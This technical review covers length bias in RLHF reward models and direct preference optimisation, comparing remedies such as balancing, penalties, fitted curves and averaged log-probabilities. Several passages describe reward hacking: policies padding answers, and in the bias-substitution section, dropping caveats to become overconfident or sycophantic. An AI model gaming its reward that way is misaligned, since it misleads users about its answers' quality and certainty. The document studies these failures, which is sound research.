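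A small bias can still have a large effect once a policy trains on it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used Skywork-Llama-8B, the model with the lowest correlation in the table, to train Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. They trained with GRPO, which normalises rewards within a group of responses to the same prompt, as *SeekJudge* does with its runs. On Arena-Hard, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. When they rescaled each reward by the response's relative length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the score reached 92.8.

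Nearly all the extra length was therefore unnecessary for the higher score. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the extra length may have lowered the score. Ordinary training raised the average length on AlpacaEval from 737 to 1,993 tokens and reduced the score from 40.1 to 33.9, whereas rescaling gave an average of 859 tokens and a score of 44.1.

Answers can also grow longer when the reward is not learned. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. On MATH500, ordinary training increased the average length from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1 per cent. A correctness check does not score length, so a better reward model would not have prevented the increase.

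### Balancing the comparisons

The most direct remedy is to remove the link between length and preference from the data. Singhal and colleagues did this by balancing the preference pairs at each length difference. For example, if the preferred response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs at random from the larger group until the two groups were equal.

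Balancing worked well on Stack. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the trained policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57 per cent of comparisons. On WebGPT the correlation also vanished, but accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy won just 44 per cent of comparisons against ordinary PPO. Balancing seems to help only when the data contain something other than length that the model can learn.

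They also tried adding pairs instead of removing them. Each new pair ranks a rejected response above one written for a different prompt, which trains the model to reward responses that answer the question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy on any of the three datasets. The resulting policy was better than ordinary PPO on Stack (58 per cent), about equal on WebGPT (49 per cent) and worse on RLCD (44 per cent).

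Pairs can also be partly balanced by length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides them by whether the preferred response is longer and uses a temperature to set each group's share of the training sample. If the longer response is preferred in 70 per cent of pairs, a temperature of 1 reduces that share to 60 per cent in the sample, and higher temperatures bring it closer to half.

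The method also includes length in the loss. It fits r − ρ × length to the preferences, where r is the network's score and ρ is a chosen constant, and after fitting it subtracts ρ × length from r again. As printed, these two steps cancel, because a network flexible enough to represent length can add ρ × length to r during fitting, and the subtraction then gives the same scores as an ordinary model. To remove length bias this way, the loss would have to add the length term during fitting, so that the term accounts for the preference for long answers, and the final score would have to leave it out.

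### Penalties on length

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token or character from the reward model's score without changing the model. The amount is hard to choose because reward models use very different scales. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common setting of 0.001 per character as a baseline, which takes 1 point off an answer of 1,000 characters. On RewardBench 2, good responses outscore bad ones by an average of 10.68 points under Skywork-Qwen-8B but only 0.005 under DeBERTa, so the same penalty would be mild for the first model and overwhelming for the second.

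Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty to the spread of recent rewards, which avoids this problem. With it, PPO still failed to improve the reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD the penalty cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, and the policy won 44 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Normalising rewards with a running mean and standard deviation worked better on WebGPT, where it cut the length from 230 to 128 tokens and the policy still won 49 per cent of comparisons. None of their changes to PPO brought the length back to the starting model's.

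Li and colleagues argue that subtracting a penalty gives the policy an easy way out, because shortening a useless answer earns as much as shortening a good one. In their experiments, task reward fell at every penalty strength they tried. They multiply instead:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With their setting of α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward, one half as long keeps 86 per cent and one twice as long keeps 60 per cent. Halving an average-length answer would therefore add 0.096 if its reward were 0.9, but only 0.011 if its reward were 0.1. This gives only partial protection against favouring poor answers because they are short. If all the responses in a group have similar rewards above zero, dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the small remaining differences, which come from length.

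The value of α also matters. Li and colleagues chose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always kept a reward at or above its group's mean. With α = 1, answers became much shorter but were only slightly better than the starting model's.

### Why dividing the score by length is not averaging

Dividing a response's score S by its number of tokens T differs from averaging token rewards, because S is a single score and not a sum of T rewards. If padding leaves S unchanged, S/T changes as though every added token had a reward of zero. In a true average, each added token contributes its own reward, which may be above or below the average so far.

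The difference is most obvious for negative scores. A bad answer of 100 tokens with a score of −2 gets −0.02 after dividing by length. If the policy pads it to 400 tokens and the score stays at −2, the result improves to −0.005. Dividing by length therefore penalises length when scores are positive and rewards it when they are negative. If each of the original 100 tokens had instead had its own reward of −0.02, adding 300 similar tokens would have left the mean at −0.02.

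Negative scores are common. According to Fein and colleagues, the average bad response on RewardBench 2 scores −1.70 under Skywork-Qwen-8B and −2.40 under AllenAI-Llama-8B. Normalising within a group before dividing by length would make the problem worse, because every response below the group's mean would then have a negative score, which extra length could raise.

Dividing a score by the answer's length also makes the ranking depend on the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose two answers to the same prompt score 6 with 300 tokens and 4 with 100 tokens. Division gives 0.02 and 0.04, so the short answer wins. Subtracting 5 from both scores gives 1 and −1, which fit the comparisons equally well, but division now gives about 0.003 and −0.01, so the long answer wins. When a model averages token rewards, adding the same constant to every token's reward doesn't change the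 ranking.

Rescaling by relative length would have the same fault if rewards could be negative, since multiplying −2 by a smaller factor brings it closer to zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting a reference answer's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1. They give training stability as their reason for this step. Their factor also penalises length much less than division does. Doubling the length of an average-length answer cuts its reward by 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under division.

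### Fitting the length curve

A penalty proportional to length is accurate only if each extra token adds the same bias. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how score varies with length from the scores of a large set of responses. They fit a smooth curve, giving nearby lengths the most weight at each point, and subtract the curve's value from each score. Suppose a 1,600-character answer scores 3.0 and a 400-character answer to the same prompt scores 2.0, but the curve's values at those lengths are 2.8 and 1.5. The corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

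The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average score on the original RewardBench by 3.11 points. But it assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Where they are better, the curve includes that difference in quality, so the correction removes it.

Fein and colleagues, who propose a rival method, tested the correction on a harder task in which the reward model picks the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The average magnitude of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116, and all four newer models now favoured shorter answers. On maths problems, the corrected models favoured longer answers, and the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices fell from 71.5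 to 67.9 per cent. One likely reason is that hard problems produce long answers with low scores, so a curve fitted across problems slopes downwards and the correction adds points to longer answers.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits the curve relating length to score during training. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from length alone, and the reward model learns to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. The fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. A constant per-token penalty strong enough for short answers would therefore penalise long ones too heavily.

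### Separating length from quality

Another group of methods models the length bias separately during fitting and discards it afterwards. *ODIN* (2024) adds two output layers, called heads, to one network and trains both on the same preferences. An extra loss term steers the length signal into one head and the quality signal into the other. Only the quality head provides rewards in policy training.

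Shen and colleagues train a main network with 7 billion parameters alongside a helper with 560 million. The helper learns at a higher rate from inputs with added random noise, so it can pick up crude features such as length but little of the meaning. Training the two together reduces the pressure on the main network to learn what the helper already explains. PPO then uses only the main network. In their plot, the main network's scores are spread more evenly across lengths.

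*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* tests three of these remedies on the same data, Anthropic's comparisons of chat responses. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns describe the answers each reward model picked as the best of eight, which GPT-4 compared with ordinary answers from the starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer response | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter response | Overall accuracy | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
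|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.72% | 56.88% | 70.14% | 68.25% | 148 |
| Length penalty | 79.76% | 59.01% | 70.45% | 69.22% | 144 |
| *ODIN* | 78.61% | 59.50% | 70.08% | 71.38% | 115 |
| Fitted curve | 73.60% | 65.70% | 69.75% | 72.59% | 125 |

The fitted curve came closest to equal accuracy on both kinds of pair, and the length penalty had little effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the remedies mainly traded errors on one kind of pair for errors on the other. Whether that is an improvement depends on why people preferred the longer responses. The fitted curve's answers also had a higher win rate than the ordinary model's without length control (76.39 per cent against 73.84), so the curve's advantage doesn't depend entirely on adjusting for length.

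Fein and colleagues instead edit a finished reward model. They average its internal states separately over verbose and concise correct solutions, take the difference as a "length direction", and remove that component from every new state before the final layer computes the score. This can correct a bias towards either long or short answers, because the final layer can no longer add or subtract points for that component. DeBERTa's correlation on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had penalised verbose solutions, now scored them above incorrect ones 75.5 per cent of the time, up from 56.2.

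Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. In the best-of-64 test, the magnitude of the average correlation within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The examples used to find the direction matter, however. For the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers instead of reusing the one from maths problems.

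### When readers want the longer answer

Anyone applying these remedies has to decide how much of the link between length and preference is a mistake. Adding a missing proof step or a second example makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate because length can reflect how informative an answer is. But in their Stack experiment, the policy trained on balanced data wrote shorter answers that won more often, so extra length isn't always needed.

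Balancing can also introduce errors on prompts where length matters. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset ask for an explanation and half ask for a quick fact. People prefer the longer answer 80 per cent of the time for explanations and 40 per cent of the time for quick facts. Overall, the longer answer wins 60 per cent of pairs, so balancing randomly drops a third of the pairs in which it wins. In the remaining data, the longer answer wins 73 per cent of the time for explanations and 31 per cent for quick facts. The model can still learn that the two kinds of prompt differ, but it will undervalue length on both.

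Correcting for length bias may lead reward models to prefer wrong answers to verbose correct ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' maths test, scored a wrong solution above a verbose correct one in almost 44 per cent of cases, even though verbosity is a minor nuisance and a wrong solution is useless. Length-controlled win rates can hide this mistake in evaluation, since they can undervalue an answer whose extra length makes it better.

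Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids some of this. Li and colleagues measure length against the average for the prompt, so answers to a question that needs 2,000 tokens are not compared with answers to one that needs 200. During training, their policy's answers first grew and then shrank as performance levelled off. The method still gives less reward to the longer of two equally scored answers. When a user asks for detail, it therefore relies on the reward model to recognise the request and score the detailed answer higher.

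### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Length is one of several surface features that affect reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also considers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing one such feature can push a policy towards others.

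They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens;
- the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84;
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41;
- accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

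Confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so RLHF alone did not cause the change.

Hedging is a plausible explanation, because it adds words and reward models give it lower scores. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy at ranking them above incorrect ones fell by 27.1 points. A policy trained to be brief can therefore drop its caveats to both shorten its answers and raise their scores.

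A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, and measure each in standard deviations. Suppose also that their correlation is −0.5, because confident answers tend to be shorter, and that the reward gives each a weight of 1. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy raises the average of each feature by its own weight minus half the other's, so both rise by 0.5. If a correction then removes the weight on length, average length ends up 0.5 below the starting model's, and average confidence ends up 1 above it, twice the earlier increase, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

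The experiment does not fully separate this mechanism from a simpler one. A policy that writes less may also reason less before it answers, which could lower accuracy on its own. The penalty was also additive, the kind Li and colleagues found harmful. Their rescaling results do not include confidence, so it is unclear whether gentler methods have the same side effect.

Other features could dominate in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. After accounting for the model and the prompt, responses that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter. Rewarding brevity might therefore encourage flattery, although the paper's training runs showed no significant change in how often the policy gave in to users.

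Checking a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an excessive one and one that shifts the bias elsewhere can produce identical results on the same test data, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The outcome of a correction also depends on which answers the policy being trained is likely to produce. They recommend using the corrected model to select answers from, or to train, at least two different starting policies, then measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness. None of the 30 published bias-correction studies they surveyed reports enough of these measurements to show that a bias has gone rather than shifted elsewhere.

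## Summed or averaged log-probabilities in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It computes each response's score from the language model's own token probabilities by summing over tokens, so the choice between a sum and a mean arises here too.

### How a policy supplies its own reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For any reward r, the policy that solves this problem is

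π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y, and Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β × log Z

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The remaining term for each response is its score, and training adjusts the policy so that these scores predict the recorded preferences.

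The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

S = β × [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)], where ℓ(t) = log[π(token t) / π_ref(token t)]

DPO is therefore a summed reward model in which each token's reward is β times its log-ratio. Unlike the summed models in earlier sections, it does not leave the constant c free, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so training can't raise every log-ratio together. For text sampled from the reference model, the expected log-ratio at each token is zero or negative, so the sum tends to fall with length. *LaSeR* found that it is zero or positive for text sampled from the trained policy, where the sum tends to rise with length.

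In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive a version that adds a KL term to each token's log-ratio, which makes the expected token score exactly zero for text from the reference model. The score then measures how much better each token is than the reference model's typical choice. This is close to the regret-based view of preferences that Knox and colleagues defend.

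Summing log-probabilities does not force DPO to prefer long answers. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's summed scores can represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt, including one that favours short answers. If DPO learns a length bias, it comes from the preference pairs or from how training fits them.

### The same change over more tokens

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-ratio of every token in a response to 0.05, making each token about 5 per cent more likely than under the reference model. A 200-token response then scores 1, and a 50-token response scores 0.25. If the log-ratios are −0.05 instead, the scores are −1 and −0.25. The table shows the preferred response's lead when one response has 200 tokens and the other has 50.

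| Log-ratio per token, preferred | Log-ratio per token, rejected | Lead if the preferred response is longer | Lead if the preferred response is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the model has learned to tell the responses apart, and the lead depends only on their combined length. In the other two rows, it has learned nothing about which response is better, yet the sum ranks one above the other. Using a mean would reduce the lead to zero in both of those rows.

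The third row matters in practice because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses. Summing then penalises the longer response, so it does not always reward length.

Length also affects the updates. As with other summed scores, every token in a pair gets a push of the same size, β × (1 − P). In the second row, 1 − P is 0.32 when the preferred response is longer and 0.68 when it is shorter. A long preferred response therefore gets less push per token than a short one, but more in total because it has four times as many tokens. When the preferred response is short, most of the total push goes toward making the long rejected response less likely.

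### Four changes to the score

The smallest change, length-normalised DPO, divides each sum of log-ratios by the response's own length. Three other methods change the score differently.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) averages the log-probabilities themselves and drops the reference model. It also subtracts a margin γ from the preferred response's lead. A lead of exactly γ therefore gives both responses equal probability, and the model predicts the recorded choice only when the lead is larger. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that SimPO thus differs from DPO in three ways.

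*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sum and adds a length term. It assumes the policy should maximise r − α × T, where α is a penalty per token. Solving for r as before gives the original score plus α × T. The length term therefore acts only during fitting, as the penalty by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section would have needed to.

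With an α of 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a lead of 1, so 1 − P falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, 1 − P rises to 0.73. At the start of training, such pairs therefore get 2.7 times as much gradient weight when the shorter response is preferred as when the longer one is.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes SamPO, a method that gives both responses the same number of terms. If the shorter response has m tokens, SamPO draws m tokens at random from the longer one and ignores the rest.

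| Method | Score of a response with T tokens | Part that changes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)] | None |
| Length-normalised DPO | (β / T) × [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)] | Weight of each log-ratio |
| SimPO | (β / T) × [log π(token 1) + … + log π(token T)] | Weight and content of each term |
| Length penalty | β × [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)] + α × T | Added length term |
| SamPO | β × [sum of m sampled log-ratios] | Number of terms |

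Averaged over the random draws, the SamPO lead is βm times the difference between the two responses' mean log-ratios, where m is the length of the shorter response. SamPO is therefore a noisy form of averaging, scaled by m.

Training can average its loss over tokens or over responses. This choice is separate from how training combines log-probabilities within each response, and it has its own length effects. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), standard DPO sums log-probabilities within each response but averages the loss over pairs.

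### SimPO without the averaging

Meng and colleagues tested their design by removing one part at a time, using two versions of Mistral 7B, an open language model. They trained Mistral-Base on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and Mistral-Instruct on pairs of its own responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent and average response lengths in characters.

| Training rule | Base: length-controlled | Base: raw | Base: length | Instruct: length-controlled | Instruct: raw | Instruct: length |
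|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 1,868 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 2,193 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 13.2 | 2,345 | 19.1 | 19.7 | 2,067 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 14.3 | – | 30.9 | 34.2 | – |
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 1,477 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 1,808 |
| DPO with averaging | 21.0 | 17.7 | – | 21.7 | 20.9 | – |

Removing the averaging lowered SimPO's length-controlled score on this benchmark by about 10 points for Mistral-Base and 13 for Mistral-Instruct, a larger drop than removing the margin caused. Longer answers can't fully explain the drop, because Mistral-Instruct's answers became 6 per cent shorter. On Arena-Hard, however, answers grew by 22 per cent for Mistral-Base and 26 per cent for Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues found that the models trained without averaging produced long, repetitive passages.

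The repetition probably comes from summing raw log-probabilities, which are never positive. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 200-token response starts at −200 and a 50-token response at −50. To match the short response's total, the long response's tokens must average −0.25, which means raising their typical probability from 37 to 78 per cent. Training on such pairs teaches the model to make long text very predictable. DPO avoids this problem because every log-ratio starts at zero.

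The experiment therefore shows that a method without a reference model needs averaging, but not that DPO does. Summed DPO beat the unaveraged version of SimPO on both models and produced shorter answers than either version of SimPO.

Meng and colleagues found further evidence of this when they correlated the length of held-out responses with the average log-probability that each trained model gave them. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Despite the stronger correlation, DPO training led to shorter answers than SimPO training on AlpacaEval 2 for three of the four models.

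The two DPO rows test averaging more directly because they keep the reference model. Averaging raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.9 points on Mistral-Base and lowered it by 5.1 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Preferred responses in UltraFeedback are noticeably longer than rejected ones, but the two are similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct pairs.

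Better data also narrowed the gap between SimPO and DPO. When a stronger reward model labelled the pairs for Llama 3 8B, both methods had a raw win rate of 47.5 per cent. SimPO led only after length control, by 53.7 to 48.2 per cent, and its answers were 11 per cent shorter.

### Tests that keep the reference model

To look for a length effect, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was longer in every pair of one subset and shorter in every pair of the other. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each subset and averaged its scores on five benchmarks.

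On the subset with longer preferred responses, DPO scored 51.0 and SamPO 50.8. On the other subset, SamPO matched the starting model's 49.7, while DPO fell to 40.6. Most of DPO's drop came from a test of instruction following, where its score fell from 37 to 6. Both methods used the same pairs, so the scoring rule made the difference. One likely cause is that most of DPO's updates made long text less likely.

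The rule mattered less on the full dataset, where DPO scored 52.0 and SamPO scored 52.8. The next table compares answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts by length-controlled win rate, in per cent.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B: win rate | Tokens | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.99 | 262 | 22.92 | 421 |
| DPO | 15.02 | 372 | 23.20 | 422 |
| DPO with scaled averaging | 14.53 | 283 | – | – |
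| Length penalty | 13.40 | 250 | 27.44 | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.84 | 336 | 31.29 | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.60 | 339 | 32.01 | 375 |

The scaled version multiplies the difference in mean log-ratios by the pair's average length, to keep scores on the same scale as the sum. It shortened answers by almost a quarter on Tulu 2 without improving the win rate. SamPO did better, but the reason is unclear because it multiplies the same difference by the shorter length, which also lets the policy move further from the reference model at the same β.

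Park and colleagues found that summed DPO trained on Anthropic's dialogue pairs gave answers about twice as long as those in the data, although preferred answers averaged only 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. The length penalty brought lengths close to the starting model's without significantly changing win rates at a given β. A penalised model with a small β could write answers as short as those of an unpenalised model with a β of 0.5 and win far more often, an improvement of close to 20 per cent on dialogue. Some of that improvement comes from the smaller β, which let the model learn more from the pairs.

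The size of α also matters. In Lu and colleagues' runs on the dialogue data, the penalty cut the average length only from 250 to 246 tokens.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Averaging has since become a common default. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses length-normalised DPO with a β of 5, on the grounds that a lead in summed log-probability partly reflects length instead of quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses the same loss for six open models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits length normalisation with more concise responses, steadier training and less sensitivity to settings. These choices show that developers prefer averaging, but not how much it improves a current model.

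Newer experiments usually change several things at once. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) combines averaging with a penalty that keeps the two responses' combined length-normalised probability near its starting value. The paper reports relative gains on Llama 3.1 8B of more than 20 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 9 per cent on general benchmarks.

Their analysis also shows that one token can cancel out many others, which dividing by length can't fix. After ordinary DPO, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was often around −10. One such token cancels 200 tokens at +0.05 whether the log-ratios are summed or averaged, because averaging shrinks every token's contribution equally. The added penalty reduced these extreme drops while leaving the other tokens' log-ratios largely unchanged.

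On mathematics, the averaged rule does not consistently beat the summed one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with a method that raises the geometric mean of token probabilities in correct solutions and lowers it in incorrect ones. On Qwen3-4B, DPO averaged 47.9 per cent and the second method 46.3. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DPO averaged 45.6 and the second method 47.4. The two were level on Llama 3.2 3B. Changing how strongly each solution affects training, while still dividing by length, raised the second method's average on Qwen3-4B to 51.8, a much larger change than the 1.6-point gap between it and DPO.

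Some new methods use the sum again. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights each token's log-ratio by the attention the language model gives that token when judging the pair. The weights add up to 1, but the method multiplies the result by T, so equal weights give the ordinary DPO sum. On Llama 3 8B it beat SimPO by up to 4 per cent on AlpacaEval, so a method can keep the sum's scale and still perform well.

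### Whether averaging still maximises a reward

The DPO sum follows from the RLHF objective, and dividing by T breaks that derivation. Suppose training makes the averaged score match people's reward r exactly, apart from a constant b for the prompt. Then

log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] = T × (r − b) / β

This policy solves the original problem for a reward of T × (r − b), which grows with length whenever r is above b. The policy can therefore depend on length even when r does not. With averaging and a β of 5, a response whose reward is 0.1 above b becomes 2.7 times as probable if it has 50 tokens and 55 times as probable if it has 200. A response whose reward is 0.1 below b becomes less probable by the same factors. Under the sum, equal rewards change the probability by the same factor at any length.

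Averaging also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model on long responses. For a pair of responses with T tokens each, averaging the log-probabilities with a β of 5 gives exactly the same loss as summing them with a β of 5/T. This equivalent β is 0.1 at 50 tokens and 0.005 at 1,000.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 447 style pairs with averaged scores, because the model could otherwise have scored the preferred responses higher on length alone. With a β of 0.5, a lead of 7 for the preferred response means that the mean log-ratios per token differ by 14. Preferred responses stayed near the reference, so the typical probability of a token in a rejected response had fallen by a factor of about 1.2 million. With summed scores, the same lead would need a total difference of 14 over the whole response.

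Meng and colleagues reply that a small learning rate and varied data keep the policy close to its starting point in practice, and they measured a fairly small KL divergence for SimPO. They acknowledge that the method needs more theoretical analysis and could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. Their later results support this reply for only some models. On Llama 3 8B, the learning rate that gave the best AlpacaEval 2 result cut accuracy on school maths problems from 78.5 to 57.4 per cent. A lower rate kept accuracy at 77.9 per cent but reduced the AlpacaEval 2 result from 53.7 to 38.8. On Gemma 2 9B, maths accuracy hardly changed at any learning rate they tried.

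In their earlier tests on Llama 3 8B, DPO, which has a reference model, damaged maths performance about as much as SimPO did. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses recovered much of SimPO's lost maths performance but lowered its AlpacaEval result by 12 points. Averaging is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the maths losses.

### Short and predictable text

A mean of raw log-probabilities gives high scores to text that is easy to predict. Suppose a 50-token answer averages −1 per token, and the model appends 150 tokens of repetition that average −0.05. The mean rises from −1 to −0.29, although the total falls from −50 to −57.5. Keeping the reference model largely prevents this, because it also assigns repetition high probability, so the log-ratios stay near zero.

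SimPO training, however, only compares the responses in its dataset and does not search for text with the highest mean log-probability. Repetition therefore becomes a problem if preferred responses contain it or if training changes the model in ways the pairs don't cover. In the Mistral experiments, Meng and colleagues saw repetition when they removed the averaging.

Very short answers are a better-documented failure. Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the dialogue pairs. SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. One reply was only "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79 per cent of the time, so the problem would not have been visible from the win rate alone. On summaries of Reddit posts, SimPO's output averaged 32 tokens and won only 33 per cent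 of comparisons, while DPO's averaged 54 and won 61 per cent. SimPO produced answers of ordinary length on Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the starting model and training settings matter as much as the rule.

Meng and colleagues also defend the mean on the grounds that it guides generation. Among the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly, almost half had the opposite order by average log-probability. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) repeats this argument for SimPO. But the probability of sampling a response depends on its total log-probability, not the mean. A 200-token response averaging −0.5 has a better mean than a 50-token response averaging −1, yet the shorter one is e^50 times as likely. The argument fits beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by average log-probability. The SimPO evaluations instead used sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and took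 the most probable token at each step on Arena-Hard.

### When the data have a length gap

The Mistral results suggest checking response lengths in the preference pairs before choosing between summing and averaging. Huang and colleagues report that preferred responses in UltraFeedback average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. In the pairs generated by Llama 3 8B, the averages are 357 and 366. Averaging has a larger length difference to correct in UltraFeedback, although individual pairs can still differ greatly in length when the averages are similar.

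A developer could still prefer averaging as a precaution, since the length gap may vary between topics and steadier training is useful in itself. But with averaging, β no longer has the same meaning for every pair, so a developer who wants a fair comparison has to tune it separately for the sum and the mean. The developer also has to examine what the trained model writes, because the shifts from one bias to another that Lamparth and colleagues describe can occur in direct preference optimisation too.
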